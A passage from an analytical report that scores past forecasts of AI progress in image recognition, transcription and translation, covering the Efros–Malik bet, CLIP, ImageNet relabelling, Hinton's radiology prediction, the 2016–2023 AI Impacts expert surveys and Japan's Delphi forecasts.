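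R-CNN's network first learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs and then adapted to the much smaller PASCAL collection. This surprised Efros, because the two collections used very different labels. He suspected that the additional photographs mattered more than their labels. Efros bet Malik that by 23 September 2015 some method would match or beat R-CNN on PASCAL without additional human labels (Efros, 2023, *The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!*). If Efros won, Malik would buy him a gelato.

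Efros lost, although he had tried to make the forecast come true. With Carl Doersch and Abhinav Gupta, he trained a network to predict how two patches from a photograph had been arranged. To do this well, the network has to learn something about objects, for example that a cat's ears are above its nose. Doersch and colleagues (2015) reported that this training significantly improved results on an earlier PASCAL test compared with starting from scratch, but it did not match learning from labels.

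The predicted result arrived about four years late. In August 2019 Facebook researchers reported in *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* that networks trained on up to 100 million unlabelled images could largely match or even exceed networks trained on labels at several tasks, including object detection. That November another Facebook team beat label-based training on PASCAL itself. Its network learned to produce similar descriptions for two altered copies of the same picture and different descriptions for different pictures. *Efficient Visual Pretraining with Contrastive Detection* (2021) extended the advantage to a harder detection test and reduced the computation required.

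These dates concern the idea behind the bet rather than its literal terms, which set a fixed score. A better detector might have reached that score sooner, even with a less useful starting network. Efros also points out that people still supply some guidance when they choose how to alter the pictures. But he was right that networks could learn to see without labels. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) reports that DINOv2, a network trained without labels or captions, surpassed a leading caption-trained network on most tests.

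### Unseen classes and single examples

An ImageNet network can only assign images to the 1,000 categories it was trained on. Adding a category normally means collecting labelled photographs of it and retraining the network. Researchers had been trying to remove this limit since before 2014, and OpenAI largely succeeded in January 2021 with CLIP.

OpenAI trained two networks together on 400 million pictures with captions from the internet. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training makes the two lists similar when the text is the picture's own caption and dissimilar when it is not. To sort pictures into new classes, a user writes a short text for each, such as "a photo of an aardvark", and CLIP picks the closest:

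chosen class = the class *k* with the highest similarity(picture, text *k*)

CLIP's top prediction was correct for 76.2% of ImageNet photographs, although it had not been trained on any of the contest's 1.28 million labelled examples. A widely used 2015 network trained on all of them was about as accurate.

However, CLIP's training data presumably included many captioned pictures of aardvarks, so the classes were new only in the sense that nobody had given it a labelled set. It did poorly on kinds of pictures that were rare in its training data, such as handwritten digits, where it scored 88%, worse than very simple programs trained on digits. The date of 2021 therefore holds for naming familiar things without labelled examples, but not for recognising things that are new to the system.

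In 2015 Brenden Lake and colleagues published a program that learned handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets after seeing each one once. When choosing among 20 characters, it made errors 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people. Two years later, a researcher quoted by Carnegie Mellon University remarked that vision programs typically needed a lot of data, while people "don't need 10,000 examples of an elephant" to know what one is. Lake's program had built-in knowledge of how people draw with a pen, which does not help with recognizing elephants.

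Learning to recognize a new class of photographs from one example took longer. In 2016 a leading system was given one photograph from each of five new classes, and it sorted further photographs into the right class less than half the time. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. By 2022 the best systems scored over 90% on the same test. They worked much like CLIP, turning each photograph into a list of numbers and choosing the class whose example had the closest list. But they had first trained on large collections that often included the supposedly new classes, so they had not really learned those classes from one example.

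Face recognition is a clearer case. An automatic passport gate can compare an unfamiliar traveller with a single photograph because its makers trained it on huge numbers of other faces. People also have years of experience before they see their first elephant, so comparing them with the machine is fairer than it sounds.

The 2016 survey asked about recognizing a new class of image from a sentence or from a photograph. Current multimodal models, which accept text and pictures together, let users define a new class either way without further training.

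### New photographs and unusual poses

Researchers had tuned their systems to the same test photographs for years, so they worried that the scores overstated the systems' accuracy. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new pictures the same way as the originals and found that accuracy fell by 4–10%. In 2019 they did the same for ImageNet, and accuracy on the new set, ImageNet-V2, fell by 11–14 percentage points.

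Another group argued in 2020 that most of this drop came from the new photographs being slightly harder than intended. That can't be the whole explanation, because the new photographs evidently reduced machines' accuracy more than people's. On object categories, the best person in the experiment by Shankar and colleagues was 4% more accurate than the best model on the original photographs and 11% more accurate on the new ones.

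ObjectNet, also from 2019, was a much harder test. Its makers asked people to photograph household objects at home from odd angles, in unexpected rooms and in unusual positions, such as a chair lying on its side. Networks that did well on ImageNet scored 40–45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet.

CLIP narrowed the gap greatly. OpenAI compared it with a network that had trained on ImageNet's labels and was equally accurate on the original photographs:

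| Test | Trained on ImageNet labels | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76% | 76% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64% | 70% |
| ObjectNet | 33% | 72% |
| Drawings, toys and other depictions | 38% | 89% |
| ImageNet-A | 3% | 77% |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because a similar network got them wrong. The other rows give a fairer comparison. In 2014, abstract depictions seemed likely to remain hard to recognize, but by 2021 they had become much easier, mainly because CLIP had learned from far more varied pictures.

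By 2026 errors in the labels had become a serious obstacle to measuring further progress. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) used trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 photographs in the set on which researchers usually report ImageNet scores. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the photographs showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed no object from any category. In 2014 Russakovsky and colleagues had estimated that 0.3% of labels were wrong, but they used a different, smaller sample and inspected mistakes made with five guesses per photograph. Allowing five guesses probably hid many wrong labels, because someone who guessed both of two similar snakes would be marked correct even if the label named the wrong one.

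Volkov and colleagues then retested current models, counting only each model's first guess. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 72.5% right by the old labels and 77.6% by the new ones. EVA-02, a specialised network that had trained on ImageNet, scored about 91% on both. The general-purpose model was still clearly worse at this task, although OpenAI has released stronger models since. Part of EVA-02's lead seems to come from familiarity with how ImageNet's images are labelled. On mislabelled photographs showing only one kind of object, it gave the corrected answer 36% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's accuracy also fell less on drawings and toys than that of most specialised networks, dropping about 2 percentage points, compared with 7 to 10 for some of the others.

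The tests of robustness also contain wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 labels in ImageNet-V2 are wrong, as are at least 436 of the 18,574 they checked in ObjectNet. Tests built from photographs that models fail on are worse, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail when the label is wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an annotator who worked without seeing the original labels judged about 39% of them wrong in one part of ImageNet-Hard. When a current model's answer differs from the label in such a test, it is often unclear which is wrong.

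Volkov and colleagues conclude that multimodal models now routinely match or exceed untrained crowd workers at labelling photographs. Trained people were still useful in an earlier study by the same group, in which annotators reviewed difficult photographs where they and an older OpenAI model had disagreed. The annotators accepted the model's answer, or added it to their own, about half the time.

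### Hinton and the radiologists

The best-known overly optimistic forecast came from Hinton, whose team had won the 2012 contest. In November 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years (by November 2021), although he allowed that it might take ten (by November 2026).

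Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, was similarly confident but gave no date. Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* quotes him as suggesting that AI could "now or in the near future" automate almost any mental task that takes a person under a second.

Hinton was right about some narrow tasks, but his five-year date was clearly too early for the whole range of a radiologist's diagnoses. In January 2020 Google researchers reported that their system had outperformed six radiologists at finding breast cancer in a set of mammograms. But radiologists look for thousands of conditions in many kinds of scan. In 2025 researchers in India tested general-purpose models on 50 difficult cases. Specialist radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and OpenAI's GPT-5 30%. Two months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 51%. Models have improved a lot in the year since,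 so the gap with specialists may be much smaller now.

A system can do well on scans from the hospital that supplied its training data but worse on scans from other hospitals. In 2018 researchers in New York found that a network trained to detect pneumonia did worse on X-rays from other hospitals in three of five comparisons. The network could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. Since pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at another, the network could improve its score by recognising the hospital instead of the disease.

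Evidence from ordinary practice is now much better, at least for breast screening. A German study published in 2025 covered more than 460,000 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists who used AI found 17.6% more cancers than those who did not, without recalling more women for further tests. The radiologists could choose when to use it, which may have affected the comparison. A Swedish trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning over 100,000 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do with AI. In the final results, from January 2026, cancers appearing between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76). Both studies show that AI helps radiologists, but neither shows that it can replace them, because radiologists still made the decisions.

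Following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have been harmful. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2025, and many had trouble filling vacancies. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that uses AI widely, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Doctors order more scans every year, and radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

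## How did the 2016 expert survey's predictions for these tasks turn out?

By mid-2026, ten years after the survey, machines could probably do at least four of its six tasks in speech, translation and image recognition. The researchers' probabilities implied an expected total of only two or three. The researchers were somewhat too cautious, but six tasks are too few to show much, and their forecasts depended on how the question was asked.

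### Who answered, and what the tasks were

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the survey in May and June 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that 352 of the 1,634 researchers they contacted replied (21%). All of those contacted had published papers at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Respondents had spent less time in the field than non-respondents (8.6 years on average, against 11.1) and had fewer citations, but Grace and colleagues considered the differences small.

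The survey covered 32 tasks, ranging from folding laundry to winning the World Series of Poker. Each respondent forecast only four, which AI Impacts picked at random. The transcription forecast therefore comes from 33 of the 352 respondents, some of whom had probably never worked on speech. The other tasks had similar numbers of respondents.

A task was feasible if a leading lab could build a system for it in under a year. Six of the tasks concern speech, translation or image recognition:

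- **Transcription:** transcribe speech in a variety of accents and a noisy environment as well as a typical human.
- **Amateur translation:** translate most kinds of text about as well as a bilingual amateur, in most widely used languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic.
- **Grouping new classes:** sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes, after training on labelled pictures of completely different classes.
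- **One-shot recognition:** see one labelled picture of a new object, such as a platypus, and then recognise it in real scenes as well as a typical human.
- **Learning from subtitles:** translate speech in a new language after learning that language only from an unlimited supply of subtitled films.
- **Rosetta stone:** translate a text in a newly discovered, difficult language as well as a team of human experts, using a single document that exists in both that language and English.

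### Two forms of the question

AI Impacts asked about half the respondents how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the others for the chance of each task being feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. These are the median answers:

| Task | Years until a 50% chance | Year this implies | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 10 | 2026 | 65% |
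| Amateur translation | 7 | 2023 | 50% |
| Grouping new classes | 4.5 | 2020 or 2021 | 50% |
| One-shot recognition | 8 | 2024 | 25% |
| Learning from subtitles | 10 | 2026 | 30% |
| Rosetta stone | 20 | 2036 | 20% |

The two columns of forecasts often disagree. For one-shot recognition, people who named a year thought success within ten years was more likely than not, while people who gave a probability put the chance at one in four. The gap is larger for grouping new classes, where people who named years put the chance at 90% after 6.5 years and people who gave probabilities put it at only 75% after 20 years.

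AI Impacts concluded that people consistently give later forecasts when asked how likely an event is within a given number of years. This is true of four of the six tasks, but not of transcription or the Rosetta stone. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked ten of the 32 tasks and found later forecasts for only five. He counted transcription among the five, although its medians show earlier forecasts.

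Many of these medians come from fewer than 20 people, so chance could explain some of the differences. But the overall effect is real, because it appeared again in a much larger survey in 2023. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives an example from that survey. Some respondents estimated the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, and their median answer was 50%. Others named the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and about 85% of them chose 2043 or earlier.

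Nobody knows which form of the question produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues combined them. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, which gave an estimate of that person's probability for any number of years *t*. Then they averaged the curves of all *n* people:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The combined forecast is the number of years at which F(t) reaches 50%. For example, if one person gives a task an 80% chance of being achieved within ten years and another gives it a 20% chance, the combined forecast is ten years, although neither person would have given that answer.

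The combined forecasts were 7.8 years for transcription, 8 for amateur translation, 9.4 for one-shot recognition, 10 for learning from subtitles and 16.6 for the Rosetta stone. The transcription forecast corresponds to early 2024, when an experiment showed that a machine had reached this level in English.

These figures depend partly on how the answers were analyzed. The curves that Grace and colleagues used have only two adjustable numbers, so they often don't fit all three of a person's answers. Adamczewski found that using curves that do fit all three barely changed the overall results of the 2023 survey, but taking the median of the curves instead of their average sometimes changed them a lot.

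The wording mattered even more for the survey's best-known question. AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast was 45 years. It asked others about every *occupation*, and the forecast was 122 years. The gap makes little sense, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation.

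In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay on AI forecasting, Alexander suggests that most respondents had no settled opinion and formed one on the spot. He compares them to Americans in a 2010 poll, who were more likely to support letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" serve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also lists such wording effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

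### How two writers graded the forecasts in 2023

Levermore graded all 32 tasks in early 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. If a public system had done a task by then, he assumed that it had been feasible a year earlier, 5.5 years after the survey. He used only the answers from people who had named years. To estimate how many successes they expected, he grouped the tasks by probability, guessed a typical probability for each group and added them up:

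(4 × 5%) + (14 × 15%) + (6 × 30%) + (5 × 55%) + (2 × 80%) + (1 × 90%) ≈ 9

He judged that 10 had happened, but thought the true number could be from 7 to 15. Of the six tasks in the table above, he counted transcription and grouping new classes as achieved.

Two versions of Levermore's post, both with the same date, give the researchers different Brier scores, 0.19 and 0.21. Applying the method he describes to his published rulings produces 0.21. That method rounds most probabilities down. For example, respondents gave transcription a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 10, so he treated their forecast for 5.5 years as 10%. Six of the ten tasks he counted as achieved had a forecast of 10% for this reason, and those six account for about 70% of the total error.

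A score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to everything, but giving all 32 tasks the same 28% chance (9 out of 32) would have scored 0.22. The researchers were therefore about right on the overall pace of progress, but their views on which tasks would come first hardly improved their score.

Levermore was more impressed, because the score worsened to 0.31 when he shuffled the forecasts randomly among the tasks. This suggested to him that the researchers knew something about which areas would advance fastest. However, he reported only one shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27. He also found that multiplying or dividing every waiting time by 1.5 worsened the score to between 0.26 and 0.29, so the researchers were not clearly too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. Progress had been faster than they forecast in writing text and code,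 and slower in games and robotics.

Alexander compared the median predicted year for each task with the year in which he thought machines had achieved it. He counted six tasks that came early and six that came late, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". Only one task, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the range the researchers were 90% sure of. They had been very confident that machines would do this by the time Alexander checked, but machines had not.

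This even split is less impressive than it looks, because many of the forecast dates had not yet arrived. All six tasks that came early had a median forecast date of 2026. Nine others had the same date and had not been achieved by 2023, but Alexander could not count them as late because they still had three years left. If most of them went on to miss 2026, the late tasks would outnumber the early ones.

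Alexander's tables also contradict each other. One table in his essay shows machines transcribing accented speech as well as people in 2022, but another lists this as not yet achieved. The tables conflict in the same way on making a video of a scene from a new angle. Without these two tasks, his count would be four early and six late.

### What had happened after ten years

The ten-year window closed in May and June 2026, so we can now check the probabilities that respondents gave for that period. A verdict of "not feasible" is still slightly provisional, because the definition requires only that a lab could build the system within a year. If a lab does one of the tasks for the first time before mid-2027, that task may already have been feasible in mid-2026.

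AI systems reached the transcription milestone, at least in English, which is enough because the question did not specify a language. They also reached the milestone for translating as well as an amateur. By 2025 the best systems had beaten agency translators in Chinese and Czech, and one had come close in Egyptian Arabic, so they had done well in all three languages named in the question.

Current models can also sort pictures into classes that a user has just made up and recognise an object from a single example, so grouping new classes and one-shot recognition have probably been achieved. The main doubt is whether the objects were new to the models, which have trained on pictures of almost everything, and a strict referee could reject both tasks on those grounds.

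**Learning from subtitles.** The question's phrase "films with subtitles in the new language" is ambiguous. It could mean films in which people speak the new language and the subtitles are in English, or films in which only the subtitles are in the new language.

If people in the films speak the new language, the task was very probably feasible by 2026. In 2017 Ron Weiss and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained a neural network to turn Spanish telephone calls directly into English text, without needing Spanish transcripts. Subtitled films would provide the same kind of training material, foreign speech paired with English text. OpenAI trained Whisper on about 125,000 hours of such material, though the match to the task is imperfect because Whisper also learned from transcripts in many of the same languages. But the question allows unlimited films and sets no standard of accuracy, so a leading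 lab should have been able to do it.

If only the subtitles are in the new language, the task is much harder, because the system might never hear the language spoken. It could then learn to translate the written language but would have to guess how the words sound. Nobody seems to have tested a system under either set of conditions.

**Rosetta stone.** The closest test involves Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences with translations, and asked them to translate new sentences. One of the researchers learned the language from the same materials for comparison. They scored the translations with chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference, on a scale of 0 to 100:

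| Direction | Best model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

In early 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the entire book at once, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the person. It still did worse than the person from Kalamang into English, the direction that matters for the Rosetta stone task.

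Later in 2024, Seth Aycock and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit of the grammar book came from its translated examples, and that its grammatical explanations contributed very little. A document in two languages, like the Rosetta stone, also provides translated examples, so the Kalamang results are more relevant to the task than the use of a grammar book would suggest.

However, the survey's standard was a team of experts, and the Kalamang test used a single learner. Experienced linguists would probably have done better. Models have improved greatly since 2024 and may have reached the level of an expert team by mid-2026, but there seems to be no published comparison. Kalamang may no longer be suitable for one, because the grammar book is free online and newer models may have been trained on it.

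### Scoring the six forecasts

The six probabilities for the ten-year window add up to the number of successes that respondents expected:

0.65 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 2.4

Suppose that transcription, amateur translation, grouping new classes and one-shot recognition succeeded, while learning from subtitles and the Rosetta stone did not. The squared errors, in the order of the table of forecasts, are then:

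(0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225

(0.50 − 1)² = 0.25

(0.50 − 1)² = 0.25

(0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625

(0.30 − 0)² = 0.09

(0.20 − 0)² = 0.04

Brier score = 1.315 / 6 ≈ 0.22

One-shot recognition accounts for more than 40% of the total error. Amateur translation and grouping new classes each add 0.25 whether or not they are judged to have been achieved, because respondents gave each a 50% chance.

The people who named years can also be scored, by estimating the probabilities their answers imply for 10 years. For example, they gave amateur translation a 50% chance after 7 years and a 90% chance after 15, which suggests about 65% after 10 years if the chance rises steadily in between. The same method gives 50% for transcription, 57% for one-shot recognition, 50% for learning from subtitles, 10% for the Rosetta stone and at least 90% for grouping new classes. If the last is counted as 90%, these probabilities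 add up to 3.2 expected successes.

| Ruling | Successes | Brier score, people who gave probabilities | Brier score, people who named years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: only transcription and amateur translation | 2 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Both image tasks as well | 4 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Everything except the Rosetta stone | 5 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Lenient: all six | 6 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

Most plausibly, four or five of the tasks succeeded. In either case, people who named years did much better than people who gave probabilities. If the strict ruling is right, people who named years did worse, mainly because they were so confident about grouping new classes. If five or six tasks succeeded, people who gave probabilities did worse than someone who answered 50% to everything.

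Four successes would not prove that the researchers were biased. If their probabilities of 65%, 50%, 50%, 25%, 30% and 20% were exactly right and the tasks were independent, there would still be about a 16% chance of four or more successes and a 3% chance of five or more. But the tasks were not independent, because large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data helped with all of them. A high number of successes is less surprising when one advance can bring several tasks forward together.

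### The surveys of 2019 to 2024

A 2019 follow-up by other researchers, described in *Forecasting AI Progress Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, had 296 respondents. The researchers reworded or altered many of the questions. AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with the 2016 data, because small changes in wording had made such a difference in 2016.

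AI Impacts repeated its own survey in the summer of 2022 with nearly identical questions. This time 738 people replied, or 17%. Alexander gives these median dates for the six tasks:

| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Change in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 2026 | 2027 | +1 |
| Amateur translation | 2023 | 2027 | +4 |
| Grouping new classes | 2020 or 2021 | 2025 | +4.5 |
| One-shot recognition | 2024 | 2027 | +3 |
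| Learning from subtitles | 2026 | 2028 | +2 |
| Rosetta stone | 2036 | 2032 | −4 |

Five of the six predicted dates were later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 one, despite six years of rapid progress. Respondents in 2022 expected transcription to take five more years, but OpenAI released Whisper seven weeks after the survey closed, and later versions matched or beat human listeners at recognizing speech in noise.

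Across all 32 tasks, the forecasts moved later by a median of three years. The average was only about one year because the forecasts for three tasks moved 14 to 29 years earlier: proving publishable theorems, winning a leading university mathematics contest and writing a bestselling novel.

Alexander describes the median change as halfway between zero and six years. The forecast dates would not have moved if forecasters had a fixed date in mind and learned nothing new, and they would have moved six years later if forecasters always placed a task the same number of years away. Moore found a similar habit among speech researchers, who kept placing hard problems about ten years away. The change between the two surveys was mostly a difference between groups of people, because only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016.

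Respondents in 2022 also predicted future dates for things that had already happened. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat elite professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, but the median respondent didn't expect a program good enough to win the World Series until 2027. Alexander judged that machines learned to group new classes of image in 2021, but the median respondent predicted 2025.

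Many respondents seem either not to have known how capable the best systems were or not to have thought carefully about the questions. Some may have assumed that the questions about finished tasks meant something harder, because they did not expect a survey about the future to include such tasks. To test this explanation, Alexander looked at five tasks that were unfinished at the time of the survey but that ChatGPT achieved when it came out a few months later. Respondents had no such reason to misread these questions, yet the median forecasts still put the tasks four to ten years away.

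Alexander counted nine tasks that AI had achieved by mid-2023, all earlier than the 2022 respondents expected. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order of the tasks. However, almost none of the forecast dates had passed by 2023, so few forecasts could yet have proved too early. The nine early successes are strong evidence that respondents underestimated progress on those tasks, but not that they underestimated it on all 32.

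The next survey, in October 2023, was much larger. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%, and around 250 estimates for each task. ChatGPT had come out since the previous survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that forecasts had moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11. The average predicted date moved one year earlier, and more than a year had passed between the surveys, so the average predicted wait became about two years shorter.

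Among people who named years, the forecasts for transcription and learning from subtitles moved significantly earlier, by nearly three years each. The changes for the other four speech, translation and image tasks were not statistically significant. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with the 2016 survey and found that the forecasts for 15 were still later than in 2016. Most of the researchers' forecasts had therefore not returned to their 2016 dates after being delayed in 2022, even after a year in which AI made headlines around the world.

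The form of the question also still affected the answers. In 2023, people who named years gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans within 17 years. For people who gave probabilities, the 50% point was 34 years away. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and later described the results as "coming soon" in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, but it does not seem to have published them.

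## Did forecasters systematically underestimate progress, and why did they miss?

Forecasters underestimated progress only in some areas. They usually expected people to adopt speech and translation systems sooner than they did. But between 2003 and 2015, speech researchers expected machines to take much longer to reach transcription and translation milestones than they actually took, if a result on a standard test or a working product counts as success. On stricter readings of the same milestones, some of those forecasts are unresolved and others look too optimistic.

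### The forecasts side by side

The table below scores 28 of the main forecasts in two ways. Under the generous ruling, a result on one standard test, a first product or a narrow version of the task is enough to count the forecast as met. Under the strict ruling, machines must meet the broadest reasonable reading of the forecast, for example by transcribing any recording that a careful person could.

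A forecast is "late" if the event came more than two years before the forecast date, meaning that the forecaster underestimated progress. It is "early" if the event came more than two years after that date, or if the date is long past and the event still hasn't happened. It is "right" if the event came within two years of the date, and "open" if it is too soon to tell. Years in brackets show when the event happened.

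| Made | Forecast | Kind | Date given | Generous ruling | Strict ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Dictation machines (Furui) | Feasibility | 2000 | Late (1997) | Late (1997) |
| 1994 | More people get information by voice than by telephone keys (Wilpon) | Adoption | 2000 | Early | Early |
| 1997 | Accuracy of the average transcriber (Moore's survey) | Test score | 2020 | Late (2016) | Early |
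| 1997 | Automatic, pervasive TV captions (Moore's survey) | Adoption | 2010 | Right (early 2010s, online) | Early |
| 1997 | Dictation on most new PCs (Moore's survey) | Adoption | 2000 | Early (2007) | Early |
| 1997 | Airline booking by voice is the norm (Moore's survey) | Adoption | 2007 | Early | Early |
| 1990s | Translating telephones (Kurzweil) | Feasibility | 2000s | Early (2014) | Early (2024) |
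| 1990s | Most text is dictated (Kurzweil) | Adoption | 2009 | Early | Early |
| 1990s | Pocket listening machines (Kurzweil) | Feasibility | 2019 | Right (2019) | Right (2019) |
| 2009 | Accuracy of the average transcriber (Moore's survey) | Test score | 2035 | Late (2016) | Open |
| 2009 | Automatic, pervasive TV captions (Moore's survey) | Adoption | 2020 | Late (early 2010s, online) | Early |
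| 2009 | Airline booking by voice is the norm (Moore's survey) | Adoption | 2022 | Early | Early |
| 2009 | Translating telephones (Moore's survey) | Feasibility | 2040 | Late (2014) | Late (2024) |
| 2011 | Programs stall at 85–90% on CIFAR-10 (Karpathy) | Test score | None | Late (2014) | Late (2014) |
| 2014 | An app can recognise a bird (xkcd) | Feasibility | 2019 | Late (2014) | Late (2014) |
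| 2014 | Object detection as good without human labels (Efros) | Test score | 2015 | Early (2019) | Early (2019) |
| 2015 | Accuracy of the average transcriber (Moore's survey) | Test score | 2030 | Late (2016) | Open |
| 2015 | Automatic, pervasive TV captions (Moore's survey) | Adoption | 2023 | Late (early 2010s, online) | Early |
| 2015 | Translating telephones (Moore's survey) | Feasibility | 2035 | Late (2014) | Late (2024) |
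| 2016 | Deep learning beats radiologists (Hinton) | Feasibility | 2021 | Right (2020, mammograms) | Early |
| 2016 | Transcription of accents in noise (AI Impacts) | Feasibility | 2026 | Right (2024) | Right (2024) |
| 2016 | Amateur translation (AI Impacts) | Feasibility | 2023 | Right (by 2025) | Right (by 2025) |
| 2016 | Grouping new classes of image (AI Impacts) | Feasibility | 2020 or 2021 | Right (2021) | Early |
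| 2016 | One-shot recognition (AI Impacts) | Feasibility | 2024 | Right (2022) | Early |
| 2022 | Transcription of accents in noise (AI Impacts) | Feasibility | 2027 | Late (2024) | Late (2024) |
| 2022 | Amateur translation (AI Impacts) | Feasibility | 2027 | Right (by 2025) | Right (by 2025) |
| 2022 | Grouping new classes of image (AI Impacts) | Feasibility | 2025 | Late (2021) | Open |
| 2022 | One-shot recognition (AI Impacts) | Feasibility | 2027 | Late (2022) | Open |

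The table leaves out Moore's 2021 survey, which only 21 people answered. It also leaves out the 2003 survey, to avoid counting the same question too often. Using the 2003 survey instead of the 2009 one would change only the verdict on captions under the generous ruling, from late to right.

These are the totals:

| | Forecasts | Generous: late / right / early | Strict: late / right / early / open |
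|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 9 | 2 / 2 / 5 | 1 / 1 / 7 / 0 |
| 2000s to 2012 | 5 | 4 / 0 / 1 | 2 / 0 / 2 / 1 |
| 2014 to 2016 | 10 | 4 / 5 / 1 | 2 / 2 / 5 / 1 |
| 2022 | 4 | 3 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 0 / 2 |
| Test scores | 5 | 4 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 2 / 2 |
| Feasibility | 15 | 7 / 7 / 1 | 5 / 4 / 4 / 2 |
| Adoption | 8 | 2 / 1 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 8 / 0 |
| All | 28 | 13 / 8 / 7 | 6 / 4 / 14 / 4 |

Whether forecasters underestimated progress overall depends on how strictly one judges that a milestone was met. Under the generous ruling, forecasts that were too late outnumber those that were too early by 13 to 7, which looks like underestimation, but under the strict ruling the balance reverses, with 14 too early and 6 too late.

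Even the generous result is weak evidence of bias. If misses were equally likely to be too optimistic or too pessimistic, 20 independent misses would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. These misses are also not independent, because the 28 forecasts cover only 17 events, and deep learning made several of those events happen earlier.

Seven of the forecasts give dates after 2026, so they can't yet be shown to be too early. Without them, seven forecasts were too late, seven were right and seven were too early under the generous ruling. But excluding them probably overcorrects, since it removes some of the clearest underestimates of progress, such as the 2009 median forecast of 2040 for translating telephones.

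Forecasts of adoption were mostly too early under either ruling, with all eight too early under the strict one and five under the generous one. The results for test scores and feasibility depend more on the ruling. Late forecasts outnumber early ones by 11 to 2 under the generous ruling, but there are six of each under the strict one. The strongest evidence of underestimation comes from the speech researchers of 2009 and 2015. Their forecasts for translating telephones were too late under either ruling, and their forecasts for human-level transcription were either too late or are still open.

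### Japan's national forecasts

Japan has a much larger record of expert forecasts. About every five years since 1971, it has asked experts when hundreds of technologies will arrive over the following 30 years. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. The median answer becomes the forecast. Panels of experts later judge which technologies have arrived.

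Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that twelve panels reviewed the surveys of 1971 to 1992 and judged that about 70% of the topics had come true at least partly by the end of 2009. One success was a worldwide network for booking transport and hotels, which experts surveyed in 1971 had expected in 1980.

Success was less common if each survey is judged after about 20 years, according to the Institute for Future Engineering's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011):

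| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of full successes could have fallen without the experts getting worse, because the mix of topics changed. Topics about widespread use rose from 19% of the total in 1971 to 27% in 1992, and panels often settled on "partly" for these because they were hard to judge. The 1992 survey also had very few easy topics. Experts expected fewer than 2% of its topics to come true in the short term, compared with 24% in 1971.

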